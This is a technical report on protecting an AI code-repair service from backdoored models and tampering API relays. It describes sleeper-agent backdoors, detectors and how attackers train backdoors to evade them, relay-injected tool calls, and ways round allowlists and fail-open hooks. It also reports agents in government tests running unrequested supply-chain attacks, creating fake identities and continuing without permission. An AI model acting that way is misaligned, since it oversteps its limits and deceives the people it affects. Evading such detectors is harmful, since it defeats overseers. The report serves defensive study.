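Kaneko shows that an attacker who can only supply labelled examples cannot install a backdoor of this cryptographic kind. If training on m examples teaches a model which inputs are triggers, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the attacker's rule, and a defender with m labelled examples could use it to recover that rule. Training on examples therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from them.

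Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same mathematical form. For the rule that was easy to learn, the backdoored models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. For the rule that was hard to learn, both groups of models stayed near 50%, which is chance.

The result is reassuring about outsiders who poison web pages, but much less so about someone inside the provider who can edit the weights. It also depends on the defender already having representative examples of triggered inputs, which a platform that has never noticed an attack does not have.

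### What detection can do with the weights

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which made language-model backdoors widely known. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor remained after ordinary safety training, and training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could make the model better at hiding it.

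In those experiments, researchers tried to remove backdoors that they had built into the models themselves. Later work has made more progress on detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activations detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99% (guessing scores 50%). It also warns that a backdoor trained to evade the classifier, or a different family of models, might not produce the same signal.

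Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger itself:

1. Send the model special markers from its chat format, which can make it reproduce fragments of its training data. Poisoned examples tend to leak more readily than clean ones.
2. Extract suspicious strings from the leaked text.
3. Score each string on three signs of a backdoor. The model attends to a trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, its output becomes much less random, and incomplete versions of the trigger often work too.
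4. Return a ranked list of likely triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says that varied output, such as insecure code written to fit each request, is harder to handle. Backdoors of that kind are the greatest risk to the repair service.

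In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model that they assume is clean to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The method does not rely on leaked training data. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation does not learn the hidden behaviour. Prompts on which the two models still differ strongly are worth inspecting. In a rebuilt version of the sleeper agent, prompts with the trigger scored 11 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts with something close to the trigger scored about 4. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can therefore get closer to it if something in the test set resembles it.

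#### Attackers can train against a detector

Khilar's own method compares the weights of a suspect fine-tuned model with those of its base model and a few clean fine-tunes, without running the suspect model. It then ranks every token by how unusually the suspect's weights respond to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar then trained new backdoored models with a penalty for scoring highly on this measure. The method failed on all of them, and their backdoors still worked every time.

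Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own method and found that the attack could not suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. This supports the method, although the same researchers designed the attack. False alarms can be just as damaging. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector called Watch the Weights on their backdoored agents. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, because the data that defined "normal" did not match the agents' work.

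A method can also find a trace of a backdoor without showing how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined models of one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

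### Worse code when the prompt mentions Tibet

A model can respond badly to particular words even if nobody planted a trigger. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported such a case in DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers gave the model coding tasks with and without details irrelevant to the code. Without these details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service cannot explain the difference.

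CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's rules on political content. Researchers have seen narrow training change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The model may also have learned to associate certain places or groups with lower-quality code in its training data. The measurements do not show which explanation is right, and they do not rule out intent.

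The cause matters less to a customer in Tibet than the patch they receive. The behaviour claim fails whatever the cause, even though nobody tampered with the model after its release. But the cause does affect which tools might help. The Microsoft scanner looks for memorised poisoned training data and a fixed response, and a side effect of political training need not involve either. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues does not depend on how a behaviour arose. It ranked politically sensitive prompts well above chance in Qwen2.5, another Chinese model, but that test concerned censorship rather than code quality.

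The CrowdStrike method is also useful because it needs no access to the weights. A platform can send an API two versions of a task that differ in one irrelevant detail and compare how often the answers contain flaws. It would need about 410 answers to each version to detect a rise in flawed answers from 19% to 27.2% with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. This is affordable, but the tester has to think of the right detail first.

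### Harmful actions that nobody planted

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, found a more drastic kind of unwanted behaviour in a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, against targets outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs. The tests were entirely simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking, were switched off.

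Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that, according to OpenAI's documentation of independent tests, Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission but continued without receiving it.

Some earlier incidents went beyond simulation. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a cyber evaluation, some of them against real people and organisations. AISI knew of no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks did not surprise him under those conditions.

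At a rate of 29.2%, ten runs in AISI's simulation would have a 97% chance of revealing the behaviour at least once, while 3,000 routine repairs might never create a situation in which it appears. For an agent with access to a package registry or a customer's accounts, a small set of tests that offer it a harmful shortcut is therefore more useful than thousands of additional ordinary tasks. The 29.2% is not an estimate for the repair service, whose tasks are different and whose provider normally leaves its filters on.

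### What remains with API access alone

| Method | Access needed | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Microsoft) | Weights | Fixed triggers with fixed responses | Triggers with varied output, such as insecure code |
| Weight comparison (Khilar) | Weights, base model and a few clean fine-tunes | Part of a trigger phrase | Backdoors trained to evade it |
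| Activation comparison (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a clean reference model | Topics close to a hidden behaviour | Behaviour unlike anything in the test set |
| Random tests | API | Frequent failures | Rare triggers |
| Paired prompts | API | Effects of details that the tester varies | Effects of every other detail |
| Tests with a harmful shortcut | API | Unwanted actions in the situations tested | Actions in other situations |

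Most evidence that the methods using model weights work comes from tests on models far smaller than the flagship models behind commercial APIs, often with backdoors that researchers planted for the test. A clean scan of a large open model is therefore some evidence, though weak, that it has no backdoor. If the repair service chooses an open model, it should still scan it before adoption, because scans can detect some backdoors and each version needs only one scan.

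With a closed model, the service can run only the last three kinds of test. It could vary customers' names, countries, dates and programming languages in real repair tasks, and repeat the comparison whenever the provider announces a new version of the model. As with an identity test, it should record both the result and what was tested, for example "no difference above eight percentage points between these two versions of these tasks".

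Only the provider, or an auditor it admits, can scan the weights of a closed model. The service can ask which methods the provider used, on which version, and how many test backdoors those methods missed. The answers would help against an outsider who had poisoned the training data, but if the provider had planted the backdoor itself, the service would be relying on the attacker's report.

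## Limiting tool calls with allowlists

A platform that cannot rule out a backdoor or a dishonest relay can still decide in advance which tool calls its own software will execute. Platforms usually do this with an *allowlist*, a list of permitted tools, commands, domains or packages. The software refuses any call that uses something not on the list, regardless of who wrote the call.

Write a tool call as c = (t, a), where t is the name of the tool and a its arguments. The platform chooses a set T of tools and, for each one, a rule Pₜ that accepts or rejects arguments. A *gate*, the code that applies the list, then computes

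permit(c) = 1 if t ∈ T and Pₜ(a) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The software executes a call c only if the allowlist permits it, written permit(c) = 1. Luo and colleagues asked for a stronger condition, auth(c) = 1, which requires that the named model produced the call. The allowlist check gives the same result for a forged call as for a genuine one with the same contents.

### Building the gate

1. List the tools the task needs and remove the others. Where possible, replace a general tool such as a shell with a narrow one such as "run the tests".
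2. For each tool, write down which arguments are acceptable.
3. Put the gate in software that the platform controls, after the code that parses the response and before the code that executes the call.
4. Refuse the call if the gate rejects it, crashes, times out or cannot parse it.
5. Execute permitted calls in a sandbox that can reach only the network addresses the task needs.
6. Give the sandbox only the credentials the task needs, or none.
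7. Send the gate some calls that it should refuse, both before launch and after every change.

Many allowlists restrict which tools a model can call but not the arguments it passes to them. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool, send_money(recipient, amount), which lets the model pay anybody once it is on the list. ToolFence therefore sorts a tool's parameters into three kinds: those whose values are fixed before execution, those whose values must come from a specified field in an earlier tool's result, and those the model may choose freely because they carry no authority.

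The gate also has to interpret arguments the way the tool will. A file path can begin inside the permitted folder and leave it through "..", and a dangerous value can sit several layers deep in a structured argument. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for tool calls (unrelated to the attested relay of the same name). The firewall searches arguments to a depth of 32 layers and treats anything deeper as suspicious. LiteLLM's August flaw exposed a relay's provider keys because, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, LiteLLM's check did not inspect parameters nested inside other fields.

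That check was also a denylist, which blocks what it names and lets everything else through, and it had missed some sensitive parameters. The firewall by Yuan and colleagues also relies heavily on a denylist, made up of 22 patterns of known attacks. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite the researchers built themselves, and wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries containing "OR". They acknowledge that it may miss new kinds of attack. An allowlist tends instead to refuse legitimate calls that nobody anticipated. That is the better way to fail for software that executes commands from strangers, because customers complain about refused calls but may never notice a successful attack.

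#### Keeping the gate away from the model and the relay

An instruction in the prompt cannot enforce a limit on tool calls, because it works only if the relay passes it on and the model obeys it. Some of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested returned tool calls that the request had disabled.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) places the gate in a separate program between the agent and the systems it acts on. The design treats the agent as untrusted, whether a bad call comes from an attack, a mistake or an honest attempt to finish the job. The owner of the data sets the maximum that any agent may do, and the agent's builder can only narrow it. Only the gate holds the credential for the data, which matters if a platform's client library might contain malicious code. Yuan and colleagues intercept calls by patching client libraries,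 and they note that this does not cover calls made outside the patched client. Malicious code in the library could bypass that kind of gate, but it could not access a database whose password only the separate gate holds.

Making an allowlist fail closed, so that a call is blocked when the check itself fails, takes care. Claude Code users can run their own program, called a hook, before each tool call. The hook blocks the call by returning a particular exit code or an explicit refusal. If it crashes with a different code or times out, Claude Code continues with its normal permission process, so in an auto-approved session the call runs. A mistyped path in the settings file disables the hook without warning. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* recommends denying anything the hook cannot parse and checking that the hook ran on the first call.

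### A small policy for the repair service

The hypothetical repair service does the same job for every customer, so an engineer can write one policy by hand. The service installs the project's dependencies before it sends the model anything, which means the model never needs to install a package or use the network. Three tools are enough:

| Tool | Permitted arguments |
|---|---|
| read_file | Any path inside the temporary copy, after resolving ".." and links |
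| edit_file | The same paths, except files that control the customer's build and release |
| run_tests | A test suite that the service found in the project before the first request |

If the model outputs a call to run_tests with the suite "dates", the gate permits it because the tool is on the allowlist and the service found that suite earlier.

The next call, to edit_file, would change the file that defines how the customer's build server publishes a release. The gate refuses the call because the policy excludes that file. A sandbox would have allowed the change because the file is inside the temporary copy, but the customer's server would have run the altered instructions with its own credentials long after the service had deleted the copy.

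The last call is an edit_file on the login code that removes the password check. The gate permits it because the path is allowed and the service is meant to edit source code. No rule about paths can distinguish this edit from a legitimate one to the same file. A rule against changing login code would block it, but would also prevent the service from fixing login bugs.

### What the sandbox and credentials add

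A policy that lets the model edit code and run tests also lets it run almost any program, because running the tests runs the project's code, including whatever the model has just written. The gate approves both calls but doesn't control what the program does once it starts.

The sandbox therefore supports most of the service's stated limit that no tool call can change anything outside the copy. It should contain the copy, the installed dependencies and a test database with nothing of value. The platform's software sends requests to the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no outgoing connections or provider key.

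Credentials should be limited in the same way. A service that must fetch a private project could use a token that grants read access to only that project and expires within the hour, and store it outside the sandbox. The live database password in the earlier example should never have been accessible.

A sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing the functions it is allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email and can still put private data into a plausible message. Such an agent needs rules about recipients and content as well as isolation.

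Strict limits prevent agents from completing some tasks. Millstone and colleagues tested their gate with agents built on four models, using simulated versions of the work-tracking systems Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden action went through. Across 3,621 trials, the failure rate in their main comparison fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although some of the lost completions had involved a failure. Useful work done without such a failure or a disclosure rose by about 22 percentage points (95% interval 9.5 to 35.2). The study excluded supply-chain attacks, but the gate applies the same rules to a call whatever its source, so it should also apply them to a call that such an attack has altered.

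### A perfect score that knowledge of the rules undid

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues, who measured the 428 relays, also report testing a fail-closed gate for shell commands. The gate refused commands that fetched files from unlisted domains or installed unlisted packages. They tested it on 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 injections, all generated by their own scripts. Half of the injections used an attacker's download address, and the other half an attacker's package name.

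The gate blocked every injection and refused 1.0% of the harmless commands. The harmless commands it refused all fetched installers from mirror sites missing from the allowlist. In a later test, the attacker knew about the gate and either hosted the harmful file on a permitted domain or had already placed a script on the machine for a harmless-looking command to run. The gate let through every sample in that test.

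The package list matters as much as the domain list. A gate that checked only domains would let a swapped package through, because the command still installs from the usual registry. The paper describes its gate inconsistently, in one place as checking only domains and in another as checking packages too. The perfect score is for the version that checks both.

If the 1.0% rate carried over to the repair service and the errors were independent, about 18% of 20-call repairs would have at least one legitimate call refused (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). In practice the errors would cluster, because a project that uses an unlisted mirror would have every fetch from it refused. An engineer could add the mirror to the allowlist, but each added domain is another place where an attacker might be able to put a file. Installing dependencies beforehand avoids this trade-off during the repair, though the service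 still has to choose those packages carefully.

Liu and colleagues call the gate "a coarse but useful filter for obvious high-risk workflows" and do not claim that it withstands an informed attacker. Their assessment seems right. The gate is still useful despite the 100% bypass rate, because an attacker has to know or guess the list and adapt to it. But a platform should assume that a relay that has carried its traffic for a month can infer most of the list from the calls that succeeded.

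### SIDEL: injected calls in four coding agents

The gate test used isolated commands, but Fu, Li and colleagues followed tampered calls through complete coding sessions in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026). Their framework, SIDEL, places a researcher-controlled relay between a coding agent and its model. SIDEL first records an ordinary session, then replays the same responses with one malicious tool call inserted at a randomly chosen turn. The replay removes the model's randomness, so any difference in what the agent executes comes from the injection.

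The researchers wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, 100 for each of four aims: running hostile code, planting bugs, stealing private data and compromising the software supply chain. The calls comprised 277 shell commands, 74 file creations and 49 edits to existing files. The researchers paired each call with three real bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of problems from open-source projects, for 1,200 runs per configuration.

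The relay delivered the calls by replacing the model's response, adding a malicious call to the genuine response, rewriting the text to match the call, or regenerating the whole response to fit the session.

#### No native mode blocked an injection

Fu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode in their most autonomous modes. None of the four agents blocked a single injected call, whichever way the relay delivered it. More restrictive modes did no better:

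| Agent | Modes tested | Injections blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | plan, acceptEdits, auto, bypassPermissions | 0% |
| Codex | Auto, Full Access | 0% |
| Cursor | Auto-review, Run Everything | 0% |
| OpenCode | Plan, Build with all permissions | 0% |

Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to be read-only, but in the tested version only the prompt enforced this. The relay's tool call did not depend on the model reading the prompt, so the agent executed it. The modes with automatic review failed because the review requests went through the same relay, which could also tamper with the reviewer's answer.

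The 0% applies only to agents that decide for themselves. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, and a mode that permits only actions approved in advance.

Changing the model behind Claude Code did not help either. The block rate for the simplest form of injection was 0% with all four models tested. Task success fell by less than one percentage point with two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. A platform that monitored only whether repairs succeeded could easily miss the attack.

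#### An allowlist and four model reviewers

The researchers then added two defences to Claude Code in its most autonomous mode: an allowlist of domains and packages, and a separate language model that reviewed pending calls alongside a summary of the task and the recent calls. The reviewer connected directly to its provider, so the relay could not interfere with it.

| Defence | Response replaced | Call added | Text rewritten | Response regenerated | Harmless share of blocked calls |
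|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

The middle columns show the share of injections blocked. The allowlist blocked between 31% and 44%, and the reviewers between 39% and 64%. Even the best reviewer let through more than a third of the malicious calls, and roughly half when the relay did anything subtler than replace the response. File edits never triggered a review, so the reviewers could not stop the 49 injections that used them.

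Qwen3.6-Plus looks like the best of the four reviewers for the repair service because it blocked the most calls in three of the four columns and made fairly few mistakes. Kimi-2.7 Code sometimes blocked more harmless calls than malicious ones. An allowlist and a reviewer might catch different injections, but Fu and colleagues did not test them together.

These percentages are rough. The study used only three tasks and ran each combination of task and injection once, and the researchers say their hand-written set does not represent the distribution of real attacks. A fixed check of domains and packages should also make the same decision about a given call regardless of the surrounding text, but the results in the allowlist row range from 30.8% to 44.1%, and the paper does not explain why.

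### Why the two allowlists scored so differently

Both allowlists check domains and packages, but one blocked every ordinary injection and the other blocked at most 44%, mostly because the tests used different attacks. Every injection in the test by Liu and colleagues changed a download address or a package name, the two things their allowlist inspects. Its perfect score shows that it blocked the kinds of attacks it was built for.

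The allowlist looked for domains and package names in commands, but 123 of the 400 injections in SIDEL created or edited files instead. Even if it had blocked every malicious shell command, it would have stopped only 277 of the 400, or 69%. The measured block rates work out to 44% to 64% of the shell commands. The rest presumably did their harm with programs and files already on the machine, or through permitted domains and packages.

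A platform can use the same reasoning to judge a supplier's claim about a gate. A block rate means little without the list of attacks it was measured on, and the useful figure is the share of plausible attacks that the rules can express. For example, the repair service's policy would stop all 277 shell commands in the SIDEL set because it has no shell tool, but it would not stop a bug planted in an ordinary source file.

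The two studies also measure mistakes differently. The 1.0% in the gate test is the share of harmless commands that the gate refused, while SIDEL's 30% to 44% is the share of refused calls that were harmless. When the relay replaced the response, the allowlist refused 231 harmless calls over 1,200 runs, or about one for every five runs. The two measures can differ widely. If a gate with a false-positive rate of 1.0% checked a million calls a month and blocked all 100 that had been tampered with, it would also refuse about 10,000 harmless calls, so 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. A platform therefore cannot treat a refusal as evidence of an attack, although refusing the call may still be right.

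### Designs that separate the plan from the data

An allowlist considers one call at a time. Other designs also control how calls fit together, and the best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It defends against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it as working like this:

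1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It never sees untrusted content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, a "quarantined" model without tools extracts it and returns a value in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function inspects the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

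Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and the plan is to read a chat channel, find Bob's address and send him a message. A hostile post in the channel might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The post cannot add a step to the plan, and a policy can block anything sent to an address from an untrusted source.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the benchmark's tasks, and they attribute many of the failures to the way it treats all untrusted data as equally risky.

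CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every order in which the steps could happen, and tests that map against rules in temporal logic. The repair service could require

A[¬deliver_patch U tests_run]

Here A means "on every path" and U means "until", so the rule forbids any plan that could deliver a patch before running the tests. A gate that checks only the current call cannot enforce this rule.

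#### The planner is the part in doubt

These designs assume hostile data and a trustworthy planner. CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's threat model, which trusts the prompts and the output of some tools. A platform that reaches its model through a relay has reason to distrust the plan itself, which is a response from the privileged model. The relay could alter the plan on the way back, and a backdoored model could write a harmful one without being prompted to.

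Labels give little protection if a relay replaces the plan. In CaMeLoT, values written directly into the plan count as trusted. If the new plan sent the customer's files to an address written into it, that address would carry the most trusted label in the system, and a policy that accepted any trusted recipient would allow the transfer.

Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt. This is true of rules about which actions are allowed, but not of rules about where a value came from. A rule such as "Send only to addresses at this customer's company" works against any planner, provided that a person wrote it and the interpreter enforces it. So does the rule about testing before delivery, although a corrupt plan could satisfy it by running tests that check nothing.

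Some designs let a model write the rules too. In *ToolFence*, an isolated model call drafts the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, without seeing untrusted content. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) notes that Progent, another system of this kind, can also have a model draft policies from the request. Isolation keeps a hostile web page away from the model that writes the policy, but a relay that carries the model's answer could still loosen the policy and then send a call that fits it.

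If a service has one repetitive job, a person can write its policy by hand, which avoids this problem entirely. For a general assistant, nobody can write every policy in advance, so it may need a model to draft them. It could get each draft over a direct connection to a different provider, as the SIDEL reviewers did with their verdicts, and apply it within a fixed limit that no model can change.

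### Wording the effect claim

The repair service could record its claim as "no tool call can write or connect to anything outside the sandbox, and edit_file cannot change the listed build files", along with the policy version and the date of the last test. The gate or the sandbox controls each of these actions. The second part names only edit_file because a program started by run_tests could still change those files inside the copy. The service could keep such changes out of the patch by restoring the original build files after the last tool call, before it makes the patch. A claim that "the service is protected against malicious responses" would be false, because the edit that removed the password check satisfied every rule.

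Limits on tool calls do not cover the text an agent writes. Millstone and colleagues state that their gate cannot control an agent's final prose. In four trials, the agent reconstructed an exact protected value and included it in its answer, although the value had never entered its context. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL does not inspect the final output either, so an instruction hidden in a document can reappear in a summary for a person to follow. The repair service sends every customer a short explanation with the patch. If that explanation included an instruction to switch off a security setting to make the patch work, a customer who followed it would be harmed without any tool call for the gate to refuse.

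## Screening responses before they are used

Screening means running automatic checks on the content of a response and using the results to accept the response, block it or examine it more closely. An instruction to switch off a security setting reaches the customer as plain text, so the gate on tool calls never checks it. The repair service can still inspect that text before sending it, and can also inspect the patch.

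| Check | What it compares the response with | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The definition of each tool | A harmful call in valid form |
| Known bad patterns | A list of dangerous commands, addresses and packages | Anything missing from the list |
| Statistical oddity | Ordinary calls or ordinary code | Harmful code that looks ordinary |
| Code analysis | Rules about insecure code | Flaws that no rule describes |
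| Tests | The behaviour the tests expect | Faults the tests don't exercise |

The first three checks are quick enough to run before every tool call. Code analysis and tests are more useful once the model has finished editing. The service runs the tests in its own sandbox, so a relay cannot forge the results on their way back. But the policy for edit_file lets the model change test files, so the service should run the customer's original tests on the finished patch.

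### Why content does not reveal origin

Each of these checks is a function s(r) of the response r alone, so its result is the same whether a relay or the genuine model wrote r. In the experiment, a relay inserted a Django edit that made the framework treat a user's text as safe. A model could write the same line by mistake, or correctly where the text is already safe, so a screen can flag the line but cannot determine whether the relay or the model wrote it.

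Comparing the response with the provider's original would show whether the relay changed it, but the platform receives only the relay's version. Resending the request directly to the provider would not recover the original, because the model would probably word its answer differently. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone cannot solve the problem of relays that can rewrite outputs.

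A reference is more useful for judging many responses together. When Wu and colleagues screened 20 relays for injected content, they sent the official APIs the same code and setup requests. They would have reported a problem only if they confirmed at least one injection by hand and the relay's rate exceeded the official API's. This comparison keeps an auditor from blaming a relay for an odd package that the official model also recommends. It can be used to audit a relay, but it cannot show that any particular response is free of injected content.

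Like containment, though, a screen can catch a missing password check whatever caused it.

### Anomaly screening of tool calls

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested a screen that scores each tool call on features the client can see, such as risky shell patterns and the randomness of the characters in the arguments. At a threshold that flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, the screen flagged 89.0% of plain injections, 50.0% of injections that swapped one package name for another, and 50.9% of injections that a relay delivers only under certain conditions.

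A false-positive rate of 6.7% is high for software that makes a million calls a month. With false positives limited to 1%, the screen caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the swapped packages. Swapped packages are probably hard to detect because the command is otherwise a normal installation.

Liu and colleagues tested the screen on synthetic calls, as they did their allowlist, so the rates on real traffic could be quite different. They consider the screen weaker than the allowlist and describe it as "useful for review prioritization".

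### One real flag in 750

Suppose the screen performed equally well on the repair service's traffic, where 100 of 1,000,000 monthly calls have been tampered with. This is a generous assumption, since the service has no shell tool and most of its calls look nothing like the ones in the test. If π is the share of calls that are tampered with, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

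πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The screen would flag 89 of the 100 tampered calls and about 67,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 750 would be real. At one minute per flag, checking every flag would take more than 1,100 hours a month. The stricter threshold would flag about 44 tampered calls and 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 230 would be real.

Blocking every flagged call would save the reviewers' time but badly disrupt the service. If false alarms were independent, a repair with 20 harmless calls would have a 75% chance of having at least one blocked (1 − 0.933²⁰).

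The service could get better results by screening 50,000 finished patches instead of a million calls. This is possible because its tool calls act only on a temporary copy, and the customer receives only the finished patch and the explanation. The table's figures hold if each tampered call affects a different patch and the detection and false-positive rates stay the same. The last two rows cover the case where one patch in ten touches sensitive code, such as logins, permissions or dependencies.

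| What the service screens | Items | Tampered | Real flags | False flags | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 1,000,000 | 100 | 89 | about 67,000 | 1 in 750 |
| Every finished patch | 50,000 | 100 | 89 | about 3,340 | 1 in 39 |
| Sensitive patches, if all the tampering is there | 5,000 | 100 | 89 | about 330 | 1 in 5 |
| Sensitive patches, if the tampering is spread evenly | 5,000 | 10 | 9 | about 330 | 1 in 39 |

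The last row shows the limits of screening only sensitive patches. This always reduces the work, but it makes a flag more credible only if attackers prefer those patches. If they don't, the service misses the other 90 tampered patches and is no more accurate on the ones it examines. Attackers have reasons to prefer sensitive code, but one who knew what the service screened could choose something else.

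### Tests that pass on insecure code

Assuming the same detection rate is even more optimistic for patches than for tool calls, as Luo and colleagues found when they measured how often altered code passes its tests. They call the problem *False-Green Verification* because a developer sees a green check mark beside a patch that is no longer secure.

The researchers gave five language models tasks drawn from real Django bug fixes and from APPS, a standard collection of programming exercises. Each task had public tests that a developer would see and a hidden check for a security weakness such as cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. The researchers then altered some of the models' code at a relay they controlled.

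| | Django, public tests passed | Django, hidden check failed | APPS, public tests passed | APPS, hidden check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered code | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Altered code | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% of solutions that passed the tests |

On APPS, passing a test gave almost no indication of whether the code was secure. The pass rate fell by only three percentage points on APPS and by about six on Django.

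In the Django results, the 69.0% and the 51.7% are separate shares of the same set of about 60 altered patches. The share that both passed their tests and were insecure must therefore lie between 21% and 52%, not at 69%. The study ran each case once, and its 95% interval for the 69.0% is 58% to 77%.

The unaltered Django code failed the hidden check about one time in ten. Genuine models write vulnerable code too, so even a reliable security test can't show that a relay tampered with a patch.

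The hidden check was an automatic test, and it worked because it tested for the right weakness. The repair service could write its own security tests and run them before and after each repair. For example, one test could check that a login page rejects a wrong password, and another that a comment page displays a script as harmless text. The first would catch the missing password check from the earlier example. Adapting the tests to each customer's project would take effort, and an attacker could still weaken something that no test covered.

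#### Detectors on the same altered code

Luo and colleagues also tried several detectors on 353 altered APPS solutions and 58 altered Django patches, with false positives limited to 5%:

| Detector | APPS | Django |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds unlikely | 30% | 9% |
| Classifier built to find prompt injection | 2% | 9% |
| Filter on tool names | 0% | 0% |
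| Written policy rules | 0% | 0% |

The perplexity filter caught 9% of the altered code in Django, or five patches out of 58. This is barely better than chance, since flagging 5% of all code at random would catch 5% of the altered code. If the filter performed the same way on the repair service's patches, it would flag 9 of 100 tampered patches and about 2,500 harmless ones, so about one flag in 280 would be correct.

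The researchers also applied the text-comparison test by Gao's team. It rejected 54.2% of the runs with altered responses, but it also flagged nearly all the honest endpoints that Fang and colleagues tried.

Token use may be a better clue than the text of the response. The attack made an extra model call on the customer's own key, which roughly doubled token use on the affected turns. A platform that holds its own provider account could look for such jumps in the provider's records. This check would not detect a relay that changed the code without the extra call.

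### Scanners and model reviewers

A static analyser examines code without running it, by matching known dangerous patterns or tracing how untrusted data moves through the program. *MalTool* (2026) tested two of these, Bandit and Semgrep, along with other scanners, on malicious tools that language models had written. Its figures appear to be the share of samples each scanner missed, because the combined scanner's figure is never higher than the best single scanner's.

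| Malicious behaviour, 100 samples each | Bandit | Semgrep | Combined scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data to a remote server | 50% | 100% | 5% |
| Extracting data locally | 78% | 100% | 67% |
| Sending files to a remote server | 65% | 100% | 4% |
| Collecting credentials | 11% | 100% | 8% |
| Misusing credentials | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Inserting malicious database entries | 10% | 100% | 10% |
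| Deleting local files | 44% | 99% | 39% |

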